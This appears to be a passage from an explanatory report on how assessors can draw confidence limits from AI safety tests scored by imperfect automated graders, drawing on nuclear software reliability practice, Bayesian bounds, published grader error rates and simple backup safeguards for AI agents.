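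A calculation shows how doubt about the oracle could affect an assessor's confidence. Suppose the assessor is 90% confident that a system's failure rate is below 0.1%, and gives an 8% chance that the rate is higher and the oracle would catch the failures, and a 2% chance that the rate is higher and the oracle can't detect them. People check every flag, so there are no false alarms. The table shows the assessor's worst-case confidence in the 0.1% limit after a clean run, under two beliefs about systems that meet the limit.

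| Clean outputs | Acceptable systems all fail just under 0.1% of the time | Half of acceptable systems practically never fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 87% | 93% |
| 3,000 | 65% | 95% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | 96% |

In the middle column, even an acceptable system should fail about ten times in 10,000 outputs, so a test of that length with no recorded failures suggests that the oracle is faulty, as in Littlewood and Wright's example. In the last column, confidence levels off at about 96%, which is consistent with Ammann, Brilliant and Knight's finding that uncertainty about error detection can limit confidence no matter how long the test is.

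Conservative Bayesian inference could handle a grader's error rates more fully. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) gives results for tests with any number of failures. If a grader's sensitivity s and false positive rate f were known, an assessor could calculate the probability of the test results using the flagged rate, sθ + f(1 − θ), in place of the failure rate θ. If s and f were uncertain, the assessor could state beliefs about all three quantities and look for the worst combination.

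No published analysis seems to do this for a grader. In the nearest work, the 1997 guidelines treat the oracle's sensitivity as known, and Littlewood and Wright treat the oracle as simply correct or incorrect. A version for graders would have to allow for dependence between the unknowns, because a grader may often miss the failures of a system that fails in unusual ways.

Human labels would make such an analysis less pessimistic by putting an upper bound on the rate of failures that the grader misses but people catch, though not on the rate of failures that both miss.

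### What outside reviewers can check

UK nuclear regulators have dealt with doubt about test evidence partly by requiring independent review. Bishop and colleagues quote principles from 2006 that call for a team independent of the supplier to check the finished software. The principles also require an independent assessment of the whole test programme. If reviewers find weaknesses in how the supplier produced the software, the supplier must take measures to address them.

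Official guidance has been less clear about how much confidence is enough. When Bishop and colleagues wrote in 2011, IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, set target failure rates but not the confidence an assessor should have that a system meets them. A UK study group had discussed requiring assessors to be "As Confident As Reasonably Practicable", but regulators had not adopted the idea.

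AI evaluators differ in how much they disclose about their graders. FAR.AI publishes its grader's error rates and sample size, so a reader can calculate that the grader's 23.6% miss rate has a 95% interval of about 18% to 29%. An assessor could cautiously assume a sensitivity of 71%, the low end of the corresponding range. In that case, 3,000 clean outputs of the same kind would support an upper limit of 0.14% on the failure rate, instead of the 0.1% that a perfect grader would support.

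MLCommons also publishes both error rates for its jailbreak graders. But the top grade in its AILuminate benchmark is based on an uncorrected flagged rate, so it doesn't show how many of the flags were real failures.

To let outsiders check the steps from verdicts to claim, a developer would need to publish:

- the full criterion and the cut-off, with examples of borderline outputs
- who labelled the outputs, how often they disagreed and whether they saw the grader's verdicts
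- the numbers of correct flags, false alarms, misses and correct passes for the model in question
- how the developer chose the labelled outputs, including how many the grader had passed
- how the test conversations compare with real use

Publishing the labelled outputs would allow a stronger check, because another team could look for failures that the first labellers missed. Developers may have to restrict access to outputs that contain private data or dangerous instructions.

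### Large effects and rare failures

An imperfect grader can provide good evidence of a large improvement. Suppose a safeguard cuts the flagged rate from 40% to 5%. The developer doesn't know the grader's exact error rates, but has good evidence that its false positive rate was at most 10% before the change and that its sensitivity is at least 50% now. Then the original failure rate was at least (0.40 − 0.10)/0.90, or 33%, and the new one is at most 0.05/0.50, or 10%. The safeguard has reduced the failure rate by at least 23 percentage points, even if it also changed the grader's error rates within those limits.

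Smaller differences need much better evidence. If the flagged rate had fallen only from 5% to 4%, the actual failure rate could still have risen from zero to 8% within these limits, so the safeguard could have made the system worse. A developer choosing between two similar versions therefore needs human labels from both.

Absolute claims about rare failures are harder still to support, because they depend mainly on how many outputs people read. To show that a harm happens less than once in a million replies, people would have to read about three million replies. Critics are therefore right that graded tests can't establish very low failure rates on their own, although they can still reveal a serious problem.

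### Evidence that doesn't depend on the grader

When the evidence doesn't support a safety claim, assessors can check whether a weaker claim would be enough, as they did for the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in the UK. In the early 1990s, its main software protection system was supposed to fail on no more than one demand in 10,000, but Bishop and colleagues recount that experts couldn't agree that the evidence justified this. The assessors reviewed the safety case for the whole plant and found that a limit of one in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware system provided a second line of protection. Later testing of the software supported the weaker claim with high confidence.

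Littlewood and Rushby analysed a similar design, in which a complex system does the work and a much simpler one can bring everything to a safe state. The simple system may be perfect, meaning it never fails, and assessors can look for evidence of this in its design. For an AI agent that pays invoices, the simple system could be a short program that blocks any payment above a set amount or to an account that isn't on an approved list.

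If P_A is the probability that the complex system fails, P_B the probability that the simple one is imperfect, and C the probability of a fault that defeats both, the probability of a dangerous failure is at most

C + (1 − C)P_A P_B

The formula rests on the cautious assumption that an imperfect protection fails whenever the complex system does. If P_A and P_B are both one in 1,000 and C is one in 100,000, the result is about 1.1 in 100,000. Testers would need to show only that the agent fails less than once in 1,000 payments, which human reviewers could feasibly check. About nine-tenths of the remaining risk comes from shared faults, such as a payment rule the designers misunderstood when they built both the agent and the protection.

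Such a design works only where a simple rule can identify the dangerous action. A short program can check an amount and an account number, but it can't determine whether a reply about a child's fever is safe. A second language model could be used to assess such replies, but developers would then have to measure that model's errors too.
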